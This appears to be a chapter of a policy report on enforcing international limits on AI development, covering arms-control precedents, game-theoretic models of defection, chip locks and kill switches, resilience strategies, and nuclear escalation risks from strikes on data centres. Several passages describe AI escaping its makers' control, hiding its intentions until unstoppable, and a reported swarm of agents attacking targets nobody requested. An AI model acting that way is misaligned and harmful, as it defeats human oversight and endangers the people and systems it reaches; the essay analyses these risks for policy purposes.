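In his 1961 Foreign Affairs article "After Detection, What?", Fred Iklé, a RAND analyst who later ran the US arms control agency, complained that negotiators thought too much about catching violations and too little about responding to them. A government considering cheating has little reason to fear detection if it expects a weak response. Leaders of the injured country may play down the evidence to avoid a crisis or the expense of rearming. If they do respond, they may only rebuild the weapons they gave up, which leaves the violator about where it would have been with no agreement.

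Open defiance removes the excuse of uncertain evidence, but the other difficulties remain. In March 1935 Germany announced that it had an air force and would bring back conscription, both of which the Treaty of Versailles forbade. Three months later Britain signed an agreement that allowed Germany a navy 35 percent the size of Britain's. Germany had no nuclear weapons, and its army was still fairly weak.

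The diplomats who wrote the NPT in the 1960s avoided this problem by asking much less of the strongest states. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five countries that qualify now hold the permanent seats on the Security Council. They promise not to help others get nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline for disarming. Every other member has to give up nuclear weapons and accept international inspections. Any amendment needs the approval of all five nuclear-weapon states.

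The NPT therefore provides little evidence about how to stop a great power from doing something it wants to do. It does show that great powers will help restrict others when the restrictions suit them. An AI agreement modelled on it might let the United States and China continue while everyone else stopped. That would prevent a third country from building a superintelligence, but would leave the two countries most likely to build one without a limit.

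### When an agreement enforces itself

A self-enforcing agreement, which each party keeps for its own benefit, would apply to the strongest powers without an outside enforcer. Game theorists usually explain such agreements with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would do well if both cooperated, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does. Here two governments decide each year whether to keep an AI limit. The first number in each cell is country A's payoff and the second is country B's.

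| | B keeps the limit | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the limit** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A breaks it** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If they face this choice only once, both countries will break the limit. By breaking it, Country A gets 5 instead of 3 if B keeps it, and 1 instead of 0 if B breaks it too. The same is true for B, so they end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each by keeping the limit.

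Repetition can change the result. Suppose each government keeps the limit until the other breaks it, and then never keeps it again. Let *d* be the weight a government gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. It is lower if leaders are impatient, or if they doubt that the relationship will continue. Keeping the limit is worth

3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3/(1 − *d*).

A government that breaks it gets 5 this year and 1 in every later year, or 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Keeping the limit is at least as good when

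*d* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

If a government gives each year 0.8 times the weight of the year before, keeping the limit is worth 15 to it and breaking the limit is worth 9. At 0.3, the values are about 4.3 and 5.4, so the government breaks it. The only punishment is a return to having no agreement, which Iklé thought too weak. It is enough at 0.8 because the government is worse off without the agreement and cares enough about future years.

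Superintelligence could remove those years by leaving the other country without the power to punish whoever broke the limit. Suppose that whoever breaks the limit wins permanent dominance and receives 5 every year from then on. Breaking it is now worth 5/(1 − *d*), which is more than the 3/(1 − *d*) from keeping it at any weight. The advantage of breaking it grows with patience, from 4 points at a weight of 0.5 to 20 points at 0.9.

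If breaking the limit brings permanent dominance only with probability *v*, and otherwise both countries race and each get 1 a year, the condition for keeping the limit becomes *d*(1 − *v*) ≥ 0.5.

| Weight on next year (*d*) | Chance of permanent dominance above which breaking the limit pays |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 17% |
| 0.8 | 38% |
| 0.9 | 44% |

A great power may keep to a limit for years while superintelligence seems far away, then abandon the limit when its scientists report that they could reach superintelligence first. Each government would know this about its rivals and might break the limit early to avoid being second.

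### When racing endangers the racer

This result holds only if winning a race to superintelligence is worthwhile. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that it probably is not. They take two assumptions from people who want the United States to race, without trying to prove them: that superintelligence would bring decisive military power, and that governments are rational and care most about survival. They argue that on those assumptions a race would be disastrous for the country that races.

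They describe three dangers. Rivals might attack before the project was finished, as supporters of MAIM also expect. If no attack came, the developers might lose control of a system strong enough to defeat a superpower's armed forces. Building a system that strong would require a very rapid jump in AI capability, when control would be hardest. If the developers kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country's institutions, so an American project meant to protect democracy from China might end democracy in the United States.

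Suppose we change the repeated game so that a country that breaks the limit either gets 5 a year permanently or suffers a catastrophe and gets 0 a year. If the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent, breaking the limit yields 3 a year on average, the same as keeping it. Above 40 percent, a rational government would keep the limit even if it were certain to beat its rivals.

Katzke and Futerman call the resulting situation a trust dilemma. Each country prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears the other will. They illustrate it with 10 points each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table seems to have the 2 and the 0 the wrong way round for the situation they describe.)

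Let *p* be a government's confidence that the other will hold back. Holding back is worth 10*p*, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*, so holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. This is why Katzke and Futerman think verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough. They also think such a treaty would need little enforcement, and they reject Yudkowsky's call for air strikes. If leaders understood the danger, the prospect of a conflict might be "enforcement enough".

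The 11 percent figure depends heavily on the payoffs. If mutual restraint were worth 3 points instead of 10, each government would need to be at least 50 percent confident. If being left behind were worth −20 instead of 0, the figure would be about 72 percent. The −20 payoff may be closer to how a government obsessed with survival would see being left behind, since a rival's superintelligence could leave it at the rival's mercy.

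In another, less encouraging example from the same paper, an American government thinks that its own superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of escaping control. It also thinks that if it stops, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad, so it goes ahead. To make it stop, someone would have to convince it with more than 90 percent confidence that China would not build one. It would need less confidence if it also considered the risk of war and the danger to American democracy.

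The argument that the trust dilemma reduces the need for enforcement depends partly on the assumption that a country that raced would face a serious risk of attack. If rivals would never attack an AI project, racing would be safer and restraint less attractive.

The argument also explains why a state would keep a limit much better than it explains what to do when a state breaks one. Once a government decides it can control the result, the payoffs that made restraint attractive no longer apply. A successful halt could even lead to this. If researchers used the time to make AI safer, the estimated chance of catastrophe might fall from 60 to 20 percent, which would make breaking the limit attractive again in the repeated game above. Whether American and Chinese leaders believe in the danger today is a separate question.

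The need for monitoring can also make states less willing to consent. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance may also see military secrets. The problem is worst when civilian and military uses look alike and the technology is spread throughout a country's economy and armed forces, as is the case with AI in general. A superintelligence project might be easier to monitor, because it would stand out from ordinary AI work and governments could keep its chips apart from those that run military systems. Katzke and Futerman accept that this would change if developers could spread the training over many smaller sites.

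### Four ways to get consent

Governments may accept a limit for different reasons, which affect how long it is likely to last. Consent is most secure when a government thinks breaking the limit would harm its own interests whatever anyone else did. Such consent requires no inducements or threats, only enough verification to reassure each side about the other.

Other countries can also win consent by offering benefits. The NPT offers members help with peaceful nuclear technology in return for giving up the bomb, and an AI agreement could share medical research or access to approved systems. In the repeated game, a government certain to gain dominance worth 5 points a year would need at least 2 more points for every year it kept the limit. Consent is easier to win this way from a country that is behind and would otherwise get nothing than from the leader, which already owns most of what the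 others might share. The benefits also have to keep pace with what the leader thinks it could win.

A state may also consent to limits because of a threat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart 2024), an earlier MIRI report, includes a short scenario set in 2026. An American company working with the US government builds an AI system that can do almost all remote work. The United States has about 80 percent of the world's AI chips, and Chinese leaders fear that it will use the system to build superintelligence. China threatens war if the work continues. To avoid a possible nuclear war, the two governments agree to let China verify that American AI development is moving slowly. The monitoring falls mostly on the United States because China has much less computing power. China might also get access to older American models or a share of the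 economic gains.

Scher and Thiergart offer this as a plausible story, not a forecast. It reverses the usual picture of the United States enforcing a limit on China. The agreement would still need the American government's consent, since the government could refuse, but the government would have strong reasons to look for a way out. It might harden its data centres, improve its missile defences, and then tell the inspectors to leave. It could also argue that the agreement was void under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which voids any treaty obtained by threatening force in violation of the UN Charter. Consent under threat therefore lasts about as long as the threat remains believable, unless something else supports it. The Cuban settlement lasted partly because each side had got something it wanted.

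Finally, a government can consent in advance and give others the means to enforce its commitment. Baruch's list of automatic penalties was a legal version of this. For AI, the means include kill switches, chip locks and foreign sites, all of which MIRI's researchers left out of their draft treaty.

### Switches and shared sites

Barnett and Scher use the term "Off Switch" for everything needed to stop dangerous AI work worldwide on demand and keep it stopped, possibly for decades. It includes laws and institutions as well as technology. They want governments to build it before agreeing that a halt is necessary. They suggest giving it several levels, so that a small emergency would not require everything to stop. They prefer a treaty with the same duties for every country.

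Deciding who would control the switch revives the argument of 1946. Barnett and Scher mention the US government, the UN Security Council and a coalition of states as possible controllers. If the Security Council controlled it, the United States or China could veto its use. If both governments had to agree, the one defying the limits would refuse. If either could act alone, each could use the switch to cripple the other's economy in a dispute over Taiwan. A switch that always stopped both countries' chips would discourage such abuse, though the country with more chips would lose more.

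The engineering matters as much as the politics. If a chip stops only when it receives a signal, its owner can keep it running by cutting the cable. It would be harder to keep running a chip that needs regular licences, short coded messages that only the other parties could issue, perhaps once a week. A defiant government would have to bypass the licence check or do without the chip.

Scher and Thiergart describe hardware that could support such a lock. A secure processor would sit beside each AI chip, check what it was doing, and control which other chips it could exchange data with. A sealed case would destroy the chip if someone tried to open it. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

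A great power attacking these locks would have the chips in its own buildings, its best engineers, and as much time as it liked. It could practise on a few thousand chips, extract the secret keys, or look for a flaw that let it bypass the processor. Even a very destructive method might be good enough. If a government with two million H100-equivalents ruined 90 percent of them while breaking the locks, the remaining 200,000 could pass the MIRI draft's ceiling in about three and a half hours at 40 percent of peak speed. The loss would still hurt a state trying to reach superintelligence before its rivals. A government that controlled chip factories could also make new chips without locks, so inspectors would have to watch the factories as well.

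Locks may become easier to break as AI improves. Scher and Thiergart note that the largest state hacking operations today might involve the equivalent of 1,000 people working for years. With AI as capable as human experts, such an operation might have the equivalent of 100,000 experts. They expect superintelligent AI would defeat safeguards designed now and might find new ways to make chips.

Jointly monitored sites on a country's own territory have the same weakness as the plant in Ruritania, which is that soldiers can remove the inspectors. Ruritania needed a year to turn the plant's material into a bomb, but a government that seized a working data centre could start training AI models almost at once. Locks would help even if they eventually failed, because breaking them would take time and give other governments a warning.

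Data centres in another country are the hardest for their owner to recover. If the United States kept its largest clusters in Switzerland and broke the limit, Swiss officials could cut off the power. The American government would have to invade, bully or bribe Switzerland to get its chips back. That would put the United States in the position of starting a fight, whereas if the data centres were in Texas, the enforcers would have to attack first. This could matter a great deal in a nuclear crisis, where each side wants to leave the next dangerous move to the other. But a great power would be slow to put so much of its economy under foreign control, and would probably refuse if it thought it might one day want to leave the agreement. It would also have to give up building replacements at home.

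Most forms of advance consent that a great power is likely to accept are therefore reversible. They can still make a reversal slower, more expensive and harder to hide. A new president or party secretary might inherit locks that take a year to break, giving other governments time to bargain or prepare.

### Whether such rules would be fair

If the strongest states are subject only to rules they accept, the rules will bind only weaker states, which can be forced to obey. India made this objection to the NPT and refused to sign it. Its government saw no good reason why countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 should keep their weapons while all others gave them up for ever. The Indian and Brazilian governments could see an AI agreement run by the United States and China in much the same way, especially if those two countries had already taken most of the economic benefits of AI.

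The usual reply is that the strongest states may not accept equal rules. In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt a treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The NPT is less equal, but it has benefited many countries by keeping their neighbours from building bombs. If superintelligence could kill people everywhere, Brazil would be safer under an agreement that the United States and China wrote for themselves than under a fairer one that they ignored.

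That reply is strongest when the powerful states also limit themselves. The MIRI draft would at least apply the same ceiling on training to the United States, China and Brazil. The reply is much weaker for an agreement that lets the leading powers keep developing AI while others stop. The NPT's five nuclear-weapon states promised to negotiate towards disarmament, and more than half a century later they still have thousands of warheads.

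Even if every member had the same ceiling, unequal control would matter when one openly defied it, because the United States and China could veto penalties and India could not. Other members might then see little reason to keep their own promises, and the rule would start to lose their consent.

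## Preparing to live without binding limits

Some strategists assume that the United States and China will never accept binding limits on AI, or will abandon them once superintelligence looks close, so they do not want any country's safety to depend on such limits. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) urged American officials to plan for an AI crisis before they know which forecasts are right. They pointed out that the September 11 attacks, the Arab uprisings and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each upended a president's foreign policy, although officials could have foreseen many of the forces behind them.

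Quartz reads *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that AI is so valuable that nobody in the race will reliably slow down, however large the risks. A government that accepts this can prepare to withstand a rival's breakthrough, or it can try to stay ahead and make the breakthrough first.

### Riding out a rival's breakthrough

Nuclear strategists say that a country can "ride out" an attack if enough of its forces would survive to retaliate. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) applies the idea to the arrival of AGI. Frelinger and Mueller both work at RAND, and Mueller helped write RAND's first critique of MAIM. They want the United States to get through AGI's arrival without a strategic disaster, whatever course the technology takes, and with as many options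 as possible left for its leaders. They are not trying to win the race to AGI or to slow it down.

An unsigned blog review of their paper, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), lists five assumptions behind a sprint to AGI, all of which they consider fragile. The United States has to reach AGI first, the benefits have to come quickly, rivals have to refrain from attacking beforehand, the advantage has to last, and society has to cope with the disruption. Each may be plausible, but if each independently had an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only about a third.

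Frelinger and Mueller take inspiration from how the Cold War nuclear rivalry became more stable. In the early 1950s, American bombers stood on exposed airfields, where a surprise attack could have destroyed much of the force. Over the next two decades, both superpowers gained a more secure second-strike capability by putting missiles in concrete silos and on submarines, which reduced the gain from attacking first and the pressure to launch at the first alarm.

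The AI version starts with protecting the data centres and the people who run them against attack. According to the review, this means hardening sites, spreading them out, adding spare capacity and guarding key staff. The next step is to develop defences against any weapons a rival's AI might produce. If Chinese AI became good at finding submarines, for instance, the American navy would need decoys or quieter boats before China could use the advantage. The review says Frelinger and Mueller would set up a Strategic AI Response Agency and a National Intelligence Center for AI to spot such threats early and speed up the response. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) similarly argues that existing American defence programmes, designed before capable AI, cannot meet these threats alone.

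A calculation shows how the two kinds of preparation work together. Suppose Chinese leaders consider attacking American data centres because they fear coming second. Let *s* be the chance that the attack works, *D* the harm they expect from coming second, and *R* the harm American retaliation would do to China. An attack looks worthwhile when *s* × *D* exceeds *R*. The table uses invented numbers, with *R* at 20.

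| Preparations | Chance the attack works (*s*) | Harm from coming second (*D*) | Expected benefit of attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 100 | 50 |
| The United States protects its data centres | 30% | 100 | 30 |
| China develops countermeasures | 50% | 50 | 25 |
| Both | 30% | 50 | 15 |

The benefit falls below the cost only when both countries prepare. The United States can make its data centres harder to destroy and use countermeasures to reduce its own fear of a Chinese breakthrough, but it can do much less about China's fear of an American one. According to the review, Beijing might even see the hardening as preparation for a bid for dominance, which would raise *D*. So Rideout needs no treaty, but it works best if the other side does much the same.

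The United States is still poorly prepared to withstand attacks on its data centres. In March 2026 Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and another facility in Bahrain, which Balents (2026) calls the first deliberate physical attack on private data centres in military history. Data centres in the United States are not legally classed as critical infrastructure. As a result, according to American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026), no federal agency is responsible for studying new threats to them or leading the response to an attack.

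The review also questions Frelinger and Mueller's claim that Rideout would be relatively cheap, because spare capacity and dispersed sites cost money and may slow research. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, gives a reason to accept these drawbacks. He measures success by the gains from AI minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption, so a country that handles failures well could do better than one with better models.

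### Whether being first brings dominance

Rideout makes sense only if a country that comes second can still defend itself. Mazarr, whose Resilient Equilibrium closely resembles Rideout, gives several reasons to think it could. Scientists would have to validate an AI's discoveries, and factories would have to make the products. Fields such as biology are so complicated that even enormous intelligence might not produce proportionate results. He also expects the route to superintelligence to require new training methods and mixed computing systems, which makes it less likely that one country will pull ahead in everything at once.

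Military power requires much more than good AI models. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) points out that a country with the best AI for drones still needs minerals, energy, factories, trained engineers and a way to get the drones to the fighting. America's nuclear monopoly is some evidence for this view. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, yet it could not keep the Soviet Union from blockading Berlin in 1948 or testing its own bomb in 1949.

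If this is right, a government can remain secure without attacking or banning a rival's AI project, as long as it stays close behind and has its defences ready.

But unlike atomic bombs, AI may be able to build better versions of itself. *Analytical Evaluation Report* considers this the main gap in Rideout. Suppose that one country is seven months ahead when its AI takes over AI research, and that its progress then becomes ten times faster. By the time the other country reaches the same point, the leader has made 70 months' worth of progress at the old rate. The follower is still seven months behind, but the gap in capability between the two countries' systems is ten times as large. The need for factories and laboratories would slow the use of that lead to build weapons, but not to launch cyberattacks.

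Governments may also act on the belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance, even if that belief turns out to be false. Mazarr accepts that perceptions matter at least as much as reality, but in his reading, most reports on Chinese experts indicate that they expect a gradual competition. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the Biden administration's chip controls partly to the belief in irreversible dominance.

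### Keeping a lead and spending it

Amodei is the most prominent advocate of staying ahead of China and using the lead to make AI safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he called on companies to improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI's growing ability to help build its successors had made progress drastically faster since about that summer. The other was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar motives could take over much of the internet.

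His plan has three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then try to coordinate with China. He thought even an extra year or two spent making AI reliably do what its makers intend could greatly reduce the danger. He did not propose to halt training. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. It proposed American legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which is much the same as an intelligence recursion.

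Their lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down on their own. In *AI slow down*, Kumari (2026) reports Amodei's view that Chinese projects could move ahead if American companies slowed by more than their lead. He would therefore tighten controls on chips, smuggling, remote access and the theft of models, and he thinks this could widen the lead over three to five years. A lead might also let its holder set terms. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI because the leading countries can shape the rules that govern it.

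The American lead is probably too short to supply Amodei's year or two. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates it at six to seven months on publicly released models, and perhaps two months more because American companies hold their best models back. If American companies made no progress for a year while China kept its present pace, a seven-month lead would become a five-month deficit.

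ChinaTalk argues that China would probably not keep its pace during an American standstill, because its companies learn so much from American ones. They train on the outputs of American models, copy proven methods, and buy datasets once the price has fallen. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help, China would be 13 to 14 months behind. If losing access to new American models halved China's speed, the United States would be one month ahead after a one-year standstill and five months behind after a two-year standstill.

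ChinaTalk also considers a milder policy, under which companies keep building but wait longer before releasing each model. That would preserve the lead better, because Chinese companies would have less to copy, but it would not slow the growth of AI capabilities inside the laboratories. It would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack either, since OpenAI was still evaluating the agents that carried it out.

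A long lead could also provoke the attack that Rideout is supposed to prevent. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, Amodei wants the democracies' lead to be "as large as possible". Bauschard objects that such a lead could make China think it is running out of time to act, and cites a warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI before the advantage became permanent. In the calculation above, every month added to the American lead raises *D* for China.

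### AI that escapes its own makers

Both strategies deal mainly with what a rival government might do with AI. MIRI's researchers want a ban because they expect superintelligence to escape its makers' control, a danger that hardly depends on who builds it. The threat of retaliation can deter a government, which has cities to lose, but an escaped AI system may have nothing comparable to threaten. Some of Rideout's measures could make this danger worse. If engineers spread computing over many sites so that no attack could shut it down, people might also struggle to shut it down in an emergency.

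Mazarr expects loss of control to appear as a series of separate incidents, some of them very serious, before any final catastrophe. He would build systems to detect these incidents early, and his resilience programme includes better cybersecurity, public training and work on keeping AI under control. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, who worked through a fictional AI crisis, reached a similar view. Their priorities were fast analysis of AI and cyberattacks, tougher infrastructure and a detailed response plan, all of which had to be in place before the crisis.

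Such measures would help a country survive something like the internet takeover that Amodei describes, but they would not help if the first serious failure kills everyone, or if an AI system hides its intentions until it cannot be stopped. Mazarr's answer therefore depends on his forecast of gradual progress, and Amodei's account of what has happened since the summer makes that forecast harder to rely on.

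Amodei thinks people can build AI safely if they take enough time, and that well-built AI will be one of the best defences against carelessly built AI. He says Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe this. But its rivals could carry on, and a careless competitor would soon catch up with the leader. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* advises readers to expect whatever worries them about the most powerful American systems to arrive from China about six months later. In those months the leader would have to build defences strong enough to contain another country's escaped AI, or persuade or force that country to hold back. Persuasion and force both raise the problem of enforcement again.

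Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for limits on AI, calls the strategy of keeping a lead fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests, whatever one's geopolitical preferences. Cibralic (2026) argues in *The Strategist's Dilemma* that leaders may favour their own citizens, but only when choosing among strategies that do not risk catastrophic and irreversible harm to everyone. By that standard, a government would have to show that its developers could keep control of superintelligence before it counted the benefits of building it first.

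### How much enforcement would still be needed

For someone who mainly fears a rival's power, resilience makes force harder to justify because it makes a breach less dangerous. In the earlier example of a rival that might gain a lasting military advantage, countermeasures that halved the harm would cut the acceptable risk of nuclear war from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The enforcer could rely on sanctions and chip controls instead of force, even if they took years to work.

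Resilience could also make a limit easier to keep. In the repeated game, when a government values next year's results at 0.8 times this year's, it gains by breaking a limit only if its chance of permanent dominance is above about 38 percent. If rivals' preparations reduced that chance from 50 to 20 percent, the government would do better to keep the limit, even without an outside enforcer.

Amodei applies similar reasoning to agreements with China. As Kumari reports, he thinks they need either strong verification or terms modest enough that a breach would not give the violator an existential military advantage. A ban on certain dangerous uses of AI might qualify. He also mentions a possible limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement, but breaching it could give the violator a sudden lead that no rival could withstand. He considers a broad limit on AI development much harder, because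 the incentive to defect could be enormous.

None of this lowers the stakes for someone who expects superintelligence to escape. If the chance of escape is 10 percent, an escape would be as bad as nuclear war, and a strike works half the time, then the acceptable risk of the strike starting a nuclear war stays at 5 percent, however well the enforcer has prepared for a rival's weapons. But the strike would be less likely to succeed. If the violator had dispersed and hardened its data centres so that an attack worked only 30 percent of the time, the acceptable risk would fall to 3 percent, even though the project would be just as dangerous.

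## Would an attack on AI facilities lead to nuclear war?

The case for striking a data centre depends on *q*, the chance that the strike ends in nuclear war. Nobody can measure *q* directly, because no government has attacked a great power's AI project. An estimate has to draw on what nuclear-armed governments say they would do, what they did when others attacked them, and how much AI might change the balance of power. People who disagree about the risk often picture different attacks. A few missiles aimed at one building are much less likely to start a nuclear war than a campaign large enough to stop a national project.

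### What governments say about non-nuclear attacks

The United States has come closest to saying that an attack on a data centre could bring a nuclear response. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the first Trump administration said it would consider using nuclear weapons only in extreme circumstances, which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". Its examples included attacks on American or allied civilians and infrastructure, and on nuclear forces or their command and warning systems. A data centre is infrastructure, but the review did not define "significant", so it is unclear whether the loss of one large AI campus would qualify or only something like the loss of the power grid.

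In its 2022 review, the Biden administration dropped the list of examples but kept the phrase "extreme circumstances", and said that nuclear weapons also deter a narrow range of non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects. In the National Defense Strategy of January 2026, the second Trump administration promised to modernise the nuclear forces and never leave the country vulnerable to nuclear blackmail, but it did not specify which non-nuclear attacks might lead to a nuclear response. Chinese planners would have to guess whether an American president considered the largest AI data centres a vital interest.

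Some of those data centres may also serve the armed forces. The Pentagon buys cloud computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, so a missile aimed at an AI project could cut off military systems that the attacker did not know were there. If any of those systems supported nuclear command or warning, the strike would fall into the category of attack that the 2018 review treated most seriously.

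Russia's 2020 principles for nuclear deterrence allowed nuclear use against a conventional attack that threatened the state's existence. The version President Putin approved in November 2024 requires only a critical threat to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. Destroying a Russian data centre would hardly meet even this lower test.

Two other conditions in the Russian principles could matter more. Russia may use nuclear weapons if an enemy disables state or military infrastructure needed for a Russian nuclear response. It may also use them if it has reliable information that large numbers of aircraft, missiles or drones have taken off and are crossing its border. This second condition applies whatever the target, so a large enough strike on a data centre could meet it before any weapon exploded.

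On the day of its first nuclear test, in October 1964, China promised not to be the first to use nuclear weapons under any circumstances. The government repeated the pledge in an arms control white paper in November 2025. If China keeps the pledge, it will not respond to a conventional attack on a data centre with nuclear weapons.

Foreign analysts have long doubted that China's no-first-use pledge would hold in every case. *The Science of Second Artillery Campaigns*, a 2004 textbook for China's missile force, discussed lowering the nuclear threshold if a stronger enemy threatened conventional strikes on nuclear power stations, large dams or major cities. The textbook is not policy, and the strikes it describes could kill huge numbers of civilians, while an attack on a remote data centre would not. But it shows that Chinese officers have considered nuclear threats in response to conventional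 attacks on infrastructure.

Chinese officials also worry that conventional weapons could destroy their nuclear forces. In June 2025 American B-2 bombers flew undetected to Iran and dropped bunker-busting bombs on its underground nuclear sites. A US Air Force think tank concluded that the raid may have raised concern in China's defence circles about the security of China's own deterrent (Washington Times, 2026). China keeps much of its nuclear infrastructure underground, in a complex said to include some 3,000 miles of tunnels. American planners might well choose the same aircraft and bombs for a strike on a fortified Chinese data centre, and the B-2 can also carry nuclear bombs.

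Chinese state media have so far hinted at nuclear danger without making a threat. According to the Global Times commentary on the CNAS report, what a strike on Chinese data centres would mean between nuclear powers "needs no elaboration".

### Attacks that stayed conventional

Governments keep their nuclear doctrines vague on purpose, because an enemy that knew the exact threshold could attack just below it. Their behaviour under attack may therefore be better evidence of when they would use nuclear weapons than their declarations are. States have attacked nuclear-armed opponents many times, and none of the attacks in the table led to nuclear use.

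| Attack | Target | Scale | Nuclear signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| China on the Soviet Union, 1969 | Border troops on a disputed river island | 58 Soviet soldiers killed in two clashes in March; Chinese losses disputed | Soviet hints of a strike on Chinese nuclear sites; Chinese forces on alert in October |
| Egypt and Syria on Israel, 1973 | Israeli forces in occupied Sinai and the Golan Heights | More than 2,600 Israeli soldiers killed in under three weeks | Disputed reports that Israel prepared its nuclear-capable missiles |
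| Argentina on Britain, 1982 | The Falkland Islands, home to about 1,800 people | About 900 people killed in ten weeks | No British threat, though some warships sailed with nuclear depth charges |
| Pakistan on India, 1999 | Mountain posts near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir | More than 500 Indian soldiers killed in about two months | A Pakistani official's warning that his country might use any weapon it had |
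| India and Pakistan, May 2025 | Sites that India linked to militants, then air bases in both countries | Four days of missiles, drones and shelling; dozens killed | Reports, which a Pakistani minister denied, of a meeting of the body that controls Pakistan's nuclear weapons |
| Ukraine on Russia, June 2025 | Bombers at air bases deep inside Russia | 117 drones; Ukraine claimed 41 aircraft hit, while US officials estimated about 10 destroyed | No reported nuclear alert; Russia replied with conventional missiles and drones |

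Ukraine's attack is the most reassuring of these for anyone considering a strike on a data centre. Some of the bombers could carry nuclear weapons, and the attack came less than seven months after Putin listed interference with Russia's nuclear response as a reason to use nuclear weapons. Ukrainian agents smuggled the drones into Russia in trucks, and one of the bases was in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. But Russia could still launch missiles from silos, submarines and mobile launchers, so losing ten bombers only slightly reduced its ability to retaliate.

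The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is more relevant to a clash between two nuclear-armed states. Indian missiles hit Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. Pakistan attacked Indian bases in return, and the two governments agreed to a ceasefire the same day. The precedent is useful because India struck far beyond the disputed border. It is also a little frightening, because Pakistani officers had to judge quickly whether India was attacking their nuclear command.

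The closest comparison to an AI facility is the Weizmann Institute of Science near Tel Aviv, where Iranian missiles wrecked many laboratories in June 2025. Israel, which has never officially admitted to having nuclear weapons, responded with more air strikes. It already controlled much of the sky over Iran and did not need a stronger response.

Israel was in much greater danger in the 1973 war. Arnan Azaryahu, an aide to one of Prime Minister Golda Meir's ministers, later told the historian Avner Cohen that on the second day of the war Defence Minister Moshe Dayan had suggested preparing for a demonstration nuclear explosion. Meir refused. If the account is right, Israel's nuclear restraint depended partly on Meir overruling Dayan when the army seemed close to defeat.

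### Preventive attacks that leaders rejected

Leaders have also considered attacking a great power to stop a dangerous weapons programme and decided against it. After 1945 some American officers and officials wanted to fight the Soviet Union before it could build a nuclear arsenal. In August 1950 Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly suggested starting a war "to compel cooperation for peace", and the Truman administration disowned the speech.

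Truman's advisers had rejected preventive war that April in NSC-68, a secret paper on American strategy. They judged that an atomic attack would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender and that its army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. They also thought a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans. President Eisenhower told reporters in 1954 that he would not seriously listen to anyone who proposed preventive war.

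The Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test, as William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson show from declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000/01). In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, ask whether Nikita Khrushchev would join in or tolerate action against the Chinese programme. Khrushchev showed no interest. A State Department planner, Robert Johnson, then argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the military balance enough to justify the political damage and military risk of a strike. American intelligence might also have missed some sites, and China could rebuild the others. In September 1964, a month before China's first test, President Johnson and his senior advisers decided they would rather let the test happen than make an unprovoked attack alone.

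The Soviet Union considered much the same attack in 1969, after the border clashes. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear sites. The reasons the Soviets did not attack are less certain. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, wrote that Defence Minister Andrei Grechko favoured a nuclear attack, while other officers expected it to lead to a long war against an enormous population. He added that warnings from the Soviet embassy in Washington that the United States would not stand aside contributed to the decision not to attack. In October China and the Soviet Union began border talks.

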